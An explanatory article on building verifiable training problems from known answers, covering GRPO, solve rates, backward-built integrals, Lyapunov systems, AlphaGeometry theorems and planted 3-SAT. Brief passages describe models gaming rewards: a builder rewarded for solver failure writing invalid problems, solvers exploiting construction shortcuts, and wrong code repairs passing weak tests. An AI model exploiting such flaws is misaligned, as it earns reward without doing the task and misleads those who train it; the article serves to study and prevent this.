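# Constructing training problems from known answers so the builder need not solve them

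## What it means to start from the answer

Developers train AI models to reason partly by giving them large numbers of problems whose answers a computer can check. The builder of these problems needs both the problems and their answers, and can get them by choosing an answer first and then constructing a problem that it solves. For example, a program can differentiate a formula and use the result as an integration problem. It can also fill in a puzzle grid and erase most of the entries, or introduce a bug into working code to create a repair problem. The builder then has a correct answer to each problem without having to solve it.

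This is answer-first construction, which many papers call backward generation. The builder is the person, program or model that makes the problem, and the solver is the model that attempts it without seeing the answer. Much of the interest in the method comes from the possibility that a builder might set good problems it could not solve itself.

### The parts of a training problem

A training problem has three parts: a statement of the task, a checker, and a reference answer that the builder withholds from the solver. The checker (often called a "verifier" or "grader" in papers) determines whether an answer is right by comparing it with a stored answer, calculating, or running tests. For a mathematics question, the checker may only compare the solver's last line with the reference answer. For a programming task, the checker is usually a set of tests, and the reference answer is a program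 that passes them. Some tasks also include an environment in which the solver acts, such as a folder of files or a simulated website.

Developers use these problems in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The solver makes several attempts at a problem, the checker gives each attempt a 1 or a 0, and the training procedure adjusts the solver so that attempts like the successful ones become more likely. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, trace the term to Tülu 3, a published training recipe, and the method's popularity to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek-R1 used a procedure called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which scores each attempt against the others in its group:

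$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

Here $A_i$ is the score of attempt $i$, $r_i$ is its reward, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If two of eight attempts succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success scores roughly +1.73 and each failure roughly −0.58. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every score is zero and the solver learns nothing from the problem.

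### Forward and answer-first construction

The obvious way to make a problem is forward construction, in which the builder writes or samples a problem and then solves it to get the reference answer. The builder must therefore be able to solve the problems it writes. If its answer is wrong, the checker will reward the solver for making the same mistake and punish right answers. Some systems avoid a single builder's errors by letting the solver attempt the problem many times and using the most common answer as the reference. This helps on easy problems, but on hard ones the most common answer may well be wrong.

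Sometimes forward construction is hardly possible. In *Global Lyapunov functions*, Alfarano, Charton and Hayat (2024) wanted to train a model to find Lyapunov functions, which are functions that prove a system of equations stable. Most random systems are unstable, and no general method can identify the stable ones or find a Lyapunov function for a system known to be stable. So for the general case, they generated the function first and then built a system that the function proves stable.

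Answer-first construction needs an operation that is easy to do and harder to reverse, such as multiplication. For example, the builder multiplies two primes, 23 and 47, to get 1,081, then asks for two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 1,081. This takes the builder one multiplication. A solver with no better method tries the primes in order, starting with 2, 3 and 5, and succeeds at the ninth, 23. The checker can verify the solver's answer without the reference answer by multiplying the two numbers, comparing the product with 1,081, and confirming that neither number is 1.

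The gap between nine divisions and one multiplication is small, but it grows quickly as the primes get larger. A computer can multiply two random 300-digit primes in far less than a second, but no published method can recover them from the 600-digit product in a practical amount of time.

Some builders now also start from the answer when making tasks for agents, which are models that use tools over many steps. *AutoGym* (2026) describes a system that writes a blueprint of the valid solutions, the environment and the checks before building the environment. Much current practice follows this order less strictly. In *Envs-FORGE* (2026), a model writes the instruction, files, reference solution and tests together, and a task enters training only if the reference solution passes the tests. Such a builder never has to solve a finished problem from scratch, but it does have to write a working solution.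 How much easier that is than solving the problem depends on what information the builder has that the solver lacks.

### Four properties of a useful problem

A problem that is any use for training has four properties:

- It is sound. It has an answer, the statement says what is being asked, and the checker accepts all right answers and no wrong ones.
- It is hard for the solver, which fails on a good share of its attempts.
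- It is learnable, meaning that some attempts succeed.
- It is free of shortcuts, ways to the accepted answer that use traces of the construction instead of the skill the problem is meant to train.

A problem can have some of these and lack the others, and small changes to the multiplication example are enough to separate them.

Suppose the builder miscopies 1,081 as 1,087. That number is prime, so the problem has no answer. Every solver fails on it, and anyone who looks only at the solve rate (the share of attempts that the checker accepts) will mistake it for a very hard problem. The same confusion affects builders trained to set hard problems. In *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning*, Lai, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out that a model rewarded whenever the solver fails can earn that reward by writing invalid problems. In their system, the builder supplies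 a reference answer with each problem, and a separate check must accept the pair before the solver's failures count.

Starting from a correct answer shows that the problem has one, but the problem statement or the checker can still be flawed. If the statement had left out "greater than 1", the pair 1 and 1,081 would have been a correct answer and the problem would have trained nothing. Checkers can also reject correct answers, even when the reference answer is right. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of widely used mathematics checkers in which four configurations accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 percent of answers that were mathematically identical to the reference but written differently, as "0.5" is to "1/2". Software tests tend to make the opposite error and accept wrong answers. On 28.5 percent of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of code repair tasks, a persistent attacker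 found a wrong repair that passed.

The 600-digit product shows that a hard problem is not necessarily learnable. The problem is sound because it has an answer, a clear statement, and a checker that needs only a single multiplication. But it is too hard for any attempt to ever succeed, so every group of attempts scores zero and the solver learns nothing. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) uses the term "dead zone" for problems that the solver almost never solves, and notes that when the probability of success is exactly zero, no amount of sampling helps.

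When the solve rate is above zero, a group with more attempts is more likely to contain a success. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, all $K$ attempts in a group fail with probability $(1-p)^K$. *I-SDPO* (2026) calculates that with groups of 16, nearly one group in five contains no success at a solve rate of 10 percent, and fewer than three in a hundred at 20 percent. Problems that are too easy also waste effort, because a group of identical successes scores zero too. *DRIFT* (2026) therefore treats solve rates from 0.2 to 0.8 as the productive range, where at least 83.2 percent of groups contain both successes and failures.

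People who build training tasks professionally accept much harder ones. Barber and Denain, writing in the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, gathered views from 18 people at AI developers and at firms that sell such tasks. Several wanted a solve rate of at least 2 or 3 percent, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. Most of the difference from *DRIFT* comes from the number of attempts. The 83.2 percent figure fits groups of eight. At a solve rate of 2 percent, a group of eight contains at least one success only about 15 percent of the time, while a group of 128 does about 92 percent of the time. Developers who can run more attempts per problem can therefore train models on harder problems.

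Learnability also changes as the solver improves. One of the people Barber and Denain consulted would include some tasks with a solve rate of zero, because a few may come within reach later in training, and would discard tasks once the rate reached about 70 percent. But a solve rate of zero may also mean the task is impossible. Task sellers usually check for this by having a second person solve the task blind. A builder that started from the answer has less need of this check because it already has a solution. It can also start with easier versions of a problem, such as ones that use two-digit primes, and move up to three and then four digits with the same statement and checker.

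Shortcuts are the least visible fault. Imagine a builder that always uses 23 as the smaller prime. Each problem taken alone is sound, and at first the solver fails often enough to learn. What it learns is to divide by 23. Alfarano and colleagues give a cleaner case from algebra. To ask for the roots of a polynomial, a builder can start from the roots 3, 5 and 7 and write

$$P(X) = 2(X^2+1)(X-3)(X-5)(X-7).$$

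Printed in this form, the answer is there to be read off. Multiplied out, the same polynomial is

$$2X^5 - 30X^4 + 144X^3 - 240X^2 + 142X - 210,$$

which gives no such clue. The reference answer and the checker are the same in both versions, so a test of soundness would pass either one.

### Why models now build problems for other models

Training problems have become a large expense. According to Barber and Denain, a task typically costs $200 to $2,000. The news outlet The Information reported in September 2025 that the AI developer Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on training environments over the following year. The people Barber and Denain consulted said the main difficulty was making more tasks without lowering their quality, which is a strong reason to have models do the work.

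*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes an agent that collects data into a database, writes tools for consulting it, and proposes a simple task along with a solution program and a checking program. The agent then makes the task harder step by step, updating both programs each time. One resulting task is to plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou with no repeated city, hotel, attraction or restaurant, and with spending limits that depend on the price of the second night's hotel. A program can check a proposed plan against each constraint in turn, but finding a plan requires searching through a great many combinations. DeepSeek kept only tasks on which its model succeeded at least once in 100 attempts, which left 4,417 tasks in 1,827 environments.

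DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which DeepSeek used to build these tasks, scored 12 percent on a random sample of 50 of them. The best model from a rival company scored 62 percent. So a model can create tasks that it seldom solves. Some of its failures may be due to flawed tasks, though, because a checker that accepts the reference solution may still reject other correct answers.

By September 2026 DeepSeek was training its model to build better tasks, rewarding it for their difficulty and correctness. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) calls the model's ability to build its own training tasks "far from perfect" and describes using other agents alongside it. For coding tasks, one agent chooses a starting point in a software project and designs the work, and another sets up the files and removes traces that could give away the solution. Several more then attempt the task. An inspector reads their attempts and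 looks for errors and loopholes, and a repair agent fixes what the inspector finds. DeepSeek left its training algorithm essentially unchanged for this model and credits nearly all the gains from this stage of training to better tasks and environments.

If today's models write the training problems for later, stronger models, forward construction is limited because the builder can supply reliable answers only to problems it can already solve, and the stronger models need harder ones. Answer-first construction can get past this limit when it is easy to build a suitable problem from a known answer.

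### Origins

The idea is older than its use in training. People testing a heuristic algorithm, a fast method with no guarantee of success, want problems with known solutions, which are easy to make for many puzzles. To make a network with a route that visits every point once and returns to the start, one can draw such a route at random and then add other connections. Laura Sanchis and Mark Fulk studied how to construct test instances for hard problems. Abadi, Allender and colleagues then asked, in *On Generating Solved Instances of Computational Problems* (1990, first presented in 1988), under what conditions such instances stay hard for everyone except their maker. The idea reached neural networks in 2019, when Guillaume Lample and François Charton trained one on symbolic mathematics, including integration problems made by differentiating the answers. Alfarano and colleagues take the term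 "backward generation" from that work.

### The order of work

A builder first chooses a construction: inverting a mathematical operation, hiding a solution in a puzzle, breaking working code, or working back from a known fact or finished state. It then checks that the resulting problems are sound, looks for shortcuts, and judges difficulty last, because the solve rate is misleading until the other two checks are done. The misprinted 1,087 has a solve rate of zero, so it looks like a very hard problem, and the problems built on 23 look hard until the solver notices the 23.

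## Inverting a mathematical operation

In the simplest constructions, the builder runs a calculation in its easy direction and the solver has to undo it. For the earlier polynomial with roots 3, 5 and 7, the builder multiplies together $X-3$, $X-5$ and $X-7$, each of which is zero at one of the roots. The builder also multiplies by 2 and by $X^2+1$, which makes the polynomial longer without adding a real root because it is never zero for a real number. Once the product is expanded, each root affects several coefficients.

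The expanded form still contains the information about the roots that a solver needs. In $2X^5 - 30X^4 + \dots - 210$, the 30 is twice the sum of the three roots and the 210 is twice their product. Halving the polynomial reduces the 210 to 105, which every whole-number root must divide, so a solver that uses this rule has only 16 candidates to try. Using the rule is algebra, the skill the problem should train. The checker only has to substitute each proposed root and see whether the result is zero.

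The same method works for operations that are much harder to undo. *Discovering Hidden Algebraic Structures via Transformers with Rank-Aware Beam GRPO* (2025) applies it to polynomial decomposition, where the solver must find simpler polynomials that give the original when one is substituted into another. For example, substituting $x^2+x$ for $u$ in $u^2+1$ gives $x^4+2x^3+x^2+1$. The builder samples the inner and outer polynomials, substitutes, expands and collects terms. Eight settings control the number of variables, the degree, the number of terms and the size of the coefficients in these polynomials, so the builder can make the problems harder without being able to decompose polynomials.

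Every construction of this kind samples an answer, applies the easy operation to it, and cleans up the result to remove traces of how it was made. The operation rarely goes wrong when it is exact algebra, though inverting a word problem is more error-prone. Most difficulties come from the sampling, which can produce problems unlike the ones people want solved, and from the clean-up, which can remove too little or too much.

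### Integrals from derivatives

Differentiation follows a few fixed rules and always succeeds, but integration is much harder. A complete description of the Risch algorithm, which modern integration software relies on, takes more than 100 pages, and some short functions, such as $e^{x^2}$, have no integral in terms of the usual functions. Lample and Charton (2019), in *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics*, used this difference in difficulty to make training data for a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. *A Survey on the Use of Machine Learning within Computer Algebra* (2026) credits them with the first direct use of transformers for symbolic computation. They trained the model by imitation, without rewards, to write out the reference answer to each problem.

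For their backward set, they sampled random functions with up to 15 operations, differentiated them, and stored each derivative as a problem with the original function as its answer. One of their examples has the answer $\sin^{-1}(4x^4-14x^3+x^2)$. Its derivative is

$$\frac{16x^3-42x^2+2x}{\sqrt{1-(4x^4-14x^3+x^2)^2}},$$

and anyone who remembers the derivative of $\sin^{-1}$ can see the answer in it. Expanding the expression under the root gives

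$$\frac{16x^3-42x^2+2x}{\sqrt{-16x^8+112x^7-204x^6+28x^5-x^4+1}},$$

which is the same function. Mathematica, a commercial algebra program, integrated the first version and failed on the second. As with the polynomial, expanding the brackets did most of the work of making the problem hard.

Lample and Charton also made a forward set by giving random functions to SymPy, an algebra library, and keeping those it could integrate. Problems in the backward set averaged 70 symbols and their answers 21, compared with 19 and 50 in the forward set. The backward method almost never produces a short, ordinary problem like $x^3\sin x$, because it would have to generate the answer, a particular formula with 15 operations, by random sampling.

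To get more problems of this ordinary kind without an integration program, they used integration by parts. If $F$ and $G$ are random functions with derivatives $f$ and $g$, then

$$\int Fg = FG - \int fG.$$

Whenever the integral of $fG$ is already in the collection, subtracting it from $FG$ gives the integral of $Fg$. For example, with $F = x$ and $G = \sin x$, a builder that has the integral of $\sin x$ gets the integral of $x\cos x$, which is $x\sin x + \cos x$. Each new pair can then help to produce others.

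Lample and Charton trained models on different combinations of the three sets and tested each model on all three. The table gives the percentage of problems for which at least one of the model's 50 best candidates was correct. The checker differentiated each candidate and compared the result with the problem.

| Training data | Forward test | Backward test | By-parts test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 96.2 | 17.2 | 88.9 |
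| Backward | 27.5 | 99.7 | 59.2 |
| Backward and by parts | 56.1 | 99.7 | 99.5 |
| All three | 94.3 | 99.7 | 99.7 |

The model trained only on backward problems was almost perfect on new backward problems but failed on nearly three quarters of the forward ones. Lample and Charton think it had learned that integrating a formula makes it shorter, which is true of its training data but false for functions as simple as $x^5\sin x$. A high score on held-out problems from the same generator is therefore weak evidence that a model can integrate in general.

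SymPy, which had supplied all the answers in the forward set, could integrate only 30 percent of the backward test problems. So backward construction produced problems, with correct answers, that a forward builder using SymPy would have had to discard.

Lample and Charton also reported that their model beat Mathematica. On 500 backward problems, it solved 98.4 percent with a single guess, against 84 percent for Mathematica with a 30-second limit per problem. Davis (2019), in *The Use of Deep Learning for Symbolic Integration*, called this claim "very much overstated". Because all 500 problems came from the backward generator, the comparison showed that the model is very good at integrating extremely long expressions that happen to have short integrals. Davis thought it understandable that the teams behind commercial programs had not prioritized this odd category.

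Several of Davis's other objections apply to answer-first construction generally. One is that the method can leave traces in the notation. The derivative of $f(g(h(x)))$, for example, is a product of three factors, and a given program will probably always write them in the same order. The training and test problems both used that order, and nobody had checked whether the model could handle another.

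Another objection is about the clean-up. Consider

$$\int \sin^2(e^{e^x}) + \cos^2(e^{e^x})\,dx.$$

The expression to be integrated always equals 1, so the integral is just $x$. A backward builder will never produce this problem, because it simplifies each derivative before storing it and so would pair the answer $x$ with the problem "1". Simplifying removes clues to the answer, but it also removes every problem whose difficulty lies in spotting the simplification. Davis suggested adding an "uglifier" that turns simple expressions into complicated equivalents, which would be easy to do.

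The last objection is harder to fix. A small change to a backward problem almost certainly produces a function with no integral in terms of the usual functions. The model will give an answer anyway, and it will be wrong. A problem built from an answer always has one, so a solver trained only on such problems never sees a case where the right response is that no answer exists. Builders who want a solver to recognize these cases have to get unsolvable examples some other way.

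In *Symbolic Brittleness in Sequence Models*, Welleck, West and colleagues (2021) tested the published model trained on all three sets, using simple problems close to its training data. It integrated $26x^{42}$ correctly but not $88x^{42}$, although both require only raising the power to 43 and dividing by 43. Across functions of this form with coefficients up to 100, its first answer was wrong 45.5 percent of the time. The correct answer was always among its top 50, so a checker could have found it, but for functions like $17\cos(83x)$ even the top 50 lacked a correct answer in about one case in ten. The model also integrated $x^{209}$ and $x^{764}$ correctly but failed on their sum.

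These failures came from a model with more than 95 percent accuracy on every held-out test set. Near-duplicates may be part of the explanation. *Generating Elementary Integrable Expressions* (2023) points out that a generated collection contains many problems that differ only in their coefficients, and a random split puts some of them in the training set and others in the test set.

### Stable systems from Lyapunov functions

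Constructing problems from their answers was a convenience for integration, since software could already integrate many functions, but Alfarano and colleagues needed it for Lyapunov functions in all but small cases.

A dynamical system is a rule for how a list of quantities $x$ changes over time, written $\dot{x} = f(x)$, where $f$ gives the rate of change of each quantity. Suppose $f(0)=0$, so that a system at the origin stays there. The origin is stable if a system that starts close enough to it stays close forever. In 1892 the mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov proved that this holds whenever there is a smooth function $V$ with

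$$V(0)=0, \qquad V(x)>0 \text{ and } \nabla V(x)\cdot f(x)\le 0 \text{ for } x\neq 0, \qquad V(x)\to\infty \text{ as } \|x\|\to\infty.$$

The gradient $\nabla V$ lists the slope of $V$ in each direction, and $\nabla V\cdot f$ is the rate at which $V$ changes as the system moves. $V$ is like a bowl with its lowest point at the origin. The system never moves uphill, so it cannot climb out.

Suppose a builder chooses $V = x^2+2y^2$, whose gradient is $(2x, 4y)$. The obvious way to get a stable system is to set $f=-\nabla V$, so that the system moves straight downhill on $V$. This gives $\dot{x}=-2x$ and $\dot{y}=-4y$. The problem is sound, but a solver that knows how the builder works can recover $V$ by flipping the signs and integrating, which reduces a hard stability problem to easy integration.

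Alfarano and colleagues avoid this with a procedure in six steps, which this choice of $V$ can illustrate:

1. Generate a random $V$ with the required bowl shape. They add together one function with a guaranteed single minimum at the origin and another that is never negative.
2. Compute the gradient and, at each point, the directions perpendicular to it. Movement in a perpendicular direction leaves $V$ unchanged.
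3. Choose some perpendicular vectors $e^j$ and a random function $g_j$ to multiply each one. In the example, $e=(4y,-2x)$ and $g=y$ give $(4y^2,-2xy)$.
4. Generate random functions $h_i$ to vary the speed of the downhill movement in each coordinate, setting some of them to zero if desired. In the example, take $h_1=x$ and $h_2=1$.
5. Add the downhill and sideways parts, with the functions $h_i$ assigned to the coordinates by a random shuffle $\pi$:

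$$f(x) = -\left(h_{\pi(i)}^2(x)\,(\nabla V)_i(x)\right)_{i=1,\dots,n} + \sum_{j=1}^{p} g_j(x)\,e^j(x).$$

6. Expand and simplify the equations.

The example, with no shuffle, becomes

$$\dot{x} = -2x^3+4y^2, \qquad \dot{y} = -4y-2xy.$$

Along a solution, $V$ changes at the rate $-4x^4-16y^2$, which is never positive. The sideways part contributes $8xy^2$ through the first equation and $-8xy^2$ through the second, which cancel. A solver given only the two equations has to find a function for which these terms cancel. The natural first guess, $x^2+y^2$, fails because it increases at $x=3$, $y=10$.

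The squares in step 5 ensure that the downhill part never increases $V$, and the sideways part doesn't change $V$, so the reference answer is correct by construction. The range of possible systems is also very wide, because any $f$ under which $V$ never increases is the sum of a part along the gradient and a part perpendicular to it.

The choice of perpendicular vectors in step 3 matters because it can reveal $V$ to a solver. The usual choice is an orthonormal basis, a set of perpendicular vectors of length 1. To give them length 1, the builder has to divide by the length of the gradient, which in the example is $\sqrt{4x^2+16y^2}$. Step 6 is unlikely to remove this root, so a solver could find $(2x)^2+(4y)^2$ in the finished equations, recover the gradient, and integrate it to get $V$. Alfarano and colleagues instead swap two components of the gradient and change the sign of one, as in $(4y,-2x)$,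 which needs no division. With more variables, they do this for random pairs of components.

They closed a similar leak in the polynomial systems by limiting the degree of each $h_i$ to half that of the functions $g_j$. Squaring the functions $h_i$ doubles their degree, so without this limit the highest powers in the finished equations could have revealed the downhill part. Seeing either leak required knowing how the problems were constructed.

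### What the Lyapunov models learned

Backward construction also took far less processor time, at 210 hours for a million polynomial systems. Alfarano and colleagues built 100,000 systems forward by sampling random polynomial systems and running a solver that searches for Lyapunov functions that are sums of squared polynomials. This took 4,620 hours, about 220 times as long per system, and worked only for systems with two or three equations.

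A system can have infinitely many Lyapunov functions, and comparison with the reference answer would reject most correct ones, so the checkers had to test the conditions on $V$ directly. When Alfarano and colleagues ran the checkers on reference answers, they found no errors, but the checkers exceeded a ten-minute limit on 10 to 17 percent of these correct functions. Timeouts counted as failures, so the reported accuracies may be somewhat low.

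A transformer trained on backward-built polynomial systems solved 99 percent of held-out backward-built systems with one guess and 73 percent of forward-built systems with 50 guesses. Alfarano and colleagues argue that the model would have scored close to zero on the forward-built systems if it had only learned to reverse the construction. The result is good evidence that the model learned something about Lyapunov functions, but the forward test contained only small systems that an existing solver could handle.

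Some of that 73 percent came from generating up to five different systems from each function $V$, so that the solver could learn which features of the systems depend on the function they share. With one system per function, the score on the forward test was 58 percent. It rose to 76 percent with up to 25 systems per function and fell to 68 percent with up to 100, probably because a training set of fixed size then contained too few different functions.

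The same model did much worse on a related task, finding barrier functions. These mark out regions that the system cannot leave. They satisfy the weaker condition $V(x)\ge 0$, so they may be zero away from the origin. The backward-trained model scored 35 percent on systems with barrier functions found by a forward solver. Alfarano and colleagues then added small numbers of forward-built barrier examples to the million backward ones and retrained the model. The score rose to 61 percent with 30 added examples, 89 percent with 300, and 93 percent with 3,000. Adding 300 examples also raised the score on forward-built systems with true Lyapunov functions from 73 to 83 percent.

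Three hundred examples are 0.03 percent of the training set and would have taken about ten hours of processor time to make. A model seems unlikely to learn to find barrier functions from so few. More plausibly, the model had already learned most of what it needed from the backward data, and learned from the forward examples what the other kind of problem and answer looks like.

Alfarano and colleagues also tested models on random systems that had not been selected for having a known answer. They generated 100,000 systems of each of three types, discarded the obviously unstable ones, and counted how often a model found a valid Lyapunov function. A model trained on the backward data plus 300 barrier examples succeeded on 11.8 percent of polynomial systems with two or three equations and 10.1 percent of those with two to five, compared with 1.1 and 0.7 percent for their own Python version of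 the standard sum-of-squares tool. For non-polynomial systems, where no general algorithm exists, a model trained on both kinds of backward data and the same 300 examples succeeded on 12.7 percent according to a numerical check, and 8.3 percent according to a stricter checker that sometimes timed out. Many of the random systems must be unstable and have no Lyapunov function, so these percentages understate the models' success rate on solvable problems by an unknown amount.

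The backward data accounts for only part of the mixed model's success. A model trained entirely on forward-built barrier examples found functions for 11.7 percent of the smaller polynomial systems, about the same as the mixed model, and for 8.0 percent of the set with up to five equations. A smaller transformer trained on backward data alone found functions for 2.3 percent of the smaller systems, and making barrier examples 0.1 percent of the training set raised this to 9.2 percent. So the forward examples were essential for small polynomial systems, where forward construction is possible. Answer-first construction contributed more on larger systems, and it was the only source of training data for non-polynomial ones.

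Successful guesses can also become training data. Adding 1,000 verified solutions for random systems raised the success rate on a new set of the smaller polynomial systems from 11.7 to 13.5 percent. Adding 5,000 did not raise it further and lowered scores on the forward tests.

### Retests and extensions in 2026

Fu, Li and You (2026), in *SLyM*, retested the 2024 transformer alongside a new method of their own on 109 systems from published work on control engineering and 600 random systems from the three families that Alfarano and colleagues had used. In the new method, a small language model, Qwen3.5-2B, proposes which terms should appear in $V$, such as $x_1^2$ or $x_1e^{x_1}$, and an optimization program calculates the coefficients. They trained the model on 30,000 systems with known answers, including data from the 2024 study. The table gives the number of systems for which each method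 found an acceptable function.

| Method | Published systems (of 109) | Random systems (of 600) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 transformer, writing the complete function | 41 | 141 |
| 2024 transformer's terms, coefficients recalculated | 59 | 263 |
| SOSTOOLS, the standard sum-of-squares software | 68 | 174 |
| Qwen3.5-2B before training, terms only | 78 | 126 |
| Qwen3.5-2B after training on known answers, terms only | 85 | 297 |
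| Full SLyM method | 92 | 326 |

On these tests the 2024 transformer did worse than SOSTOOLS, even though SOSTOOLS cannot handle the 200 non-polynomial systems. The reversal comes partly from the baseline, since the Python version that Alfarano and colleagues had used for comparison solved only 92 of the 600 random systems here, about half as many as SOSTOOLS itself. The task also differed. Fu and colleagues accepted functions valid in a limited region around the origin, while the transformer was trained to find functions valid everywhere, which do not always exist.

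Keeping the transformer's terms and recalculating the coefficients raised its total on random systems from 141 to 263 (second row), so it had often found the right form for the function but the wrong coefficients. Similarly, the integration model produced the right form for the integral of $17\cos(83x)$ but the wrong fraction in front.

The rows for Qwen3.5-2B suggest that training on generated problems has limits. Training on systems with known answers added 171 successes on random systems from the same families but only 7 on published ones. The model had already been trained on a good deal of mathematics, which probably helped it more on textbook systems. Fu and colleagues then had the model attempt new systems, used a search program to find suitable terms for some of those it failed on, and trained it further on 820 of these results. The full method, which also uses the search program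 on test problems, solved 326 random systems and 92 published ones. As in the 2024 work, a small number of examples found by a solver supplemented a large generated set.

In *FISolver*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2026) used backward construction for first integrals, which are quantities that stay constant as a system moves, such as the energy of a frictionless pendulum. The builder chooses the quantity $V$ and one of the system's two equations, then solves for the other. With $V=x^2+y^2$ and $\dot{x}=y$, $V$ stays constant if $2xy+2y\dot{y}=0$, so the builder sets $\dot{y}=-x$. The builder only has to solve a linear equation, while the solver has to search for the formula for $V$.

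A model with 1.5 billion parameters was trained on 400,000 such problems and then with reinforcement learning. It solved 63.7 percent of a hard test set with 70 guesses per problem, while Mathematica solved 23.3 percent. On an easier set, the model solved 74.7 percent and Mathematica 74.0 percent. Both test sets came from the backward generator, so Davis's objection to the 2019 comparison also applies here.

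Zhong and colleagues also tested their approach on a family of equations that a specialized program had solved. Their original model did poorly, as the program's answers often contained dozens of operations, while the backward training problems had at most six. To sample formulas more like those answers, they trained a second model on about 2,000 of them, then built a new system around each formula it wrote. The formulas did not have to solve any existing problem, because each new system was built to have its formula as an answer. A solver trained on 340,000 of these problems scored 28.4 percent. Mixing in 7,000 forward-built examples, 2 percent of the training set, raised this to 35.4 percent. Alfarano and colleagues saw a much larger gain with barrier functions from a far smaller share of forward examples, so a few forward examples are not always enough to close the gap.

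### Theorems from random diagrams

Geometry needs a different construction because the answer is a proof, and a randomly written proof will almost certainly be wrong. In *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024) had a program derive facts first and then chose theorems from among them to train AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system. The builder therefore has a proof of each theorem before setting it as a problem.

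The builder starts with a random set of premises describing a diagram, such as a triangle with midpoints and circles. A deduction program then applies fixed rules of geometry and algebra until nothing new follows, recording which earlier facts each new one depends on. Any derived fact can serve as the conclusion of a theorem. The builder traces its dependencies back to the premises and keeps only the premises that the proof needs. These premises and the conclusion form the problem, and the recorded steps are the reference answer.

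Problems made this way would only train a model to imitate the deduction program. Hard geometry problems often require an auxiliary construction, such as a point or line that the problem does not mention. For example, one proof that a triangle with equal sides $AB$ and $AC$ has equal angles at $B$ and $C$ adds the midpoint $D$ of $BC$ and compares the triangles on either side of it. The deduction program can find this proof if the random diagram contains $D$, but the theorem can be stated with only $A$, $B$ and $C$. The builder therefore moves $D$ from the premises into the proof, so a model trained to write the proof has to learn to introduce $D$.

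This step lets the builder set problems it could not solve. The deduction program works only with the points it is given, so it may be unable to reach the conclusion without $D$. It found the proof because the random diagram already contained $D$.

From nearly a billion sets of random premises, Trinh and colleagues obtained more than 100 million distinct theorems, about 9 percent of which involved auxiliary constructions. The longest proof had 247 steps, but only about 0.05 percent of the generated proofs were longer than AlphaGeometry's average proof on the test set of 30 International Mathematical Olympiad problems. None of the test problems appeared among the generated theorems.

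At test time, a language model trained on these theorems suggests auxiliary constructions, and the deduction program tries to complete the proof. Together they solved 25 of the 30 problems. The deduction program solved 14 alone and 18 with hand-written construction rules, while the best previous method had solved 10. The model therefore learned from random diagrams to suggest useful constructions that neither the program nor the hand-written rules supplied. Unlike in the integration results, the test problems were written by people and did not come from the generator.

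Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, used the same procedure on a larger scale. Their random diagrams were twice the size, some proofs had ten times as many steps, and the training set grew to about 300 million theorems. They also rebalanced the set so that half the proofs used auxiliary constructions.

Larger diagrams made it harder to find the premises that each theorem needs. The original builder removed different subsets of points and checked whether a proof still existed, but the number of subsets grows exponentially with the number of points. The new builder goes through the points once, starting with those that no other point depends on, and discards each one that the proof doesn't need. The resulting set may not be the smallest possible, but every point left in it is needed.

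AlphaGeometry2 solved 42 of 50 problems from the 2000 to 2024 olympiads, compared with 27 for the first version and an estimated 40.9 for an average gold medallist. The second version changed the generated data, but it also had a stronger language model, a faster deduction program and a better search method, and the published results do not isolate the data's effect. Of the eight problems it did not solve, six involved inequalities or an unlimited number of points, which its formal language cannot express. The other two need advanced techniques such as inversion, which turns circles into lines. Chervonyi and colleagues had not included these techniques in the deduction program, so none of the 300 million training proofs could have used them.

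## Hiding a solution in a puzzle

A puzzle such as a Sudoku is a set of constraints that a solution must satisfy. A builder can choose the solution first and then generate constraints that it satisfies, which computer scientists call planting. A planted solution is compatible with an enormous number of constraints, and it is a correct reference answer whichever ones the builder chooses. The hard part is choosing constraints that don't reveal the solution.

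### Planting an assignment in 3-SAT

The best-studied case is a logic problem called 3-SAT, in which each variable is either true or false. A literal is a variable or its negation, and a clause is three literals joined by "or". For example, the clause "$x_1$ or not $x_4$ or $x_7$" is false only if $x_1$ is false, $x_4$ is true and $x_7$ is false. The solver has to find an assignment (a value for every variable) that makes every clause true, which can be checked by looking for a true literal in each clause.

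To plant a solution, the builder chooses an assignment $A$ by flipping a coin for each variable. For each clause, it then picks three variables at random. There are eight ways to choose which of them to negate, and exactly one makes all three literals false under $A$, so the builder picks one of the other seven at random.

*Generating provably solvable instances for testing solvers*, a blog post with code for such a generator, notes that planting can in principle produce every solvable formula, because each one has a solution to start from. But it says the distribution of problems "could definitely use some work".

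Researchers wanted planted formulas for testing programs like WalkSAT, which starts from a random assignment and repeatedly changes a variable in some unsatisfied clause. WalkSAT can find a solution but can't prove that none exists. The hardest random formulas have about 4.27 clauses per variable, and above that density almost none has a solution. When WalkSAT fails on a random formula near this threshold, the formula may be unsolvable. A complete solver, which can rule out every assignment, could filter out the unsolvable formulas, but only at sizes it can handle, while planting guarantees a solution at any size.

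This simple method leaks the answer. Each literal in a clause is true under $A$ in four of the eight patterns and false in the other four. The forbidden pattern is one where it is false, so the literal is true in four of the seven remaining patterns and agrees with $A$ with probability 4/7, or about 57 percent. A solver can therefore guess each variable by majority vote. If $x_1$ appears more often plain than negated, the solver guesses that $x_1$ is true.

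At 4.25 clauses per variable, each variable occurs 12.75 times on average. About 7.3 of these agree with $A$ and 5.5 disagree, a lead of 1.8. The lead varies randomly with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{12.75} \approx 3.6$, so its average is only half a standard deviation above zero, and the vote gets about 70 percent of variables right. At ten times that density, the average lead is 18.2 and the standard deviation is 11.3, so the vote gets about 95 percent right. Abadi and colleagues noted that with $n$ variables, some constant multiple of $n \ln n$ clauses is enough for the vote to recover the whole assignment with high probability.

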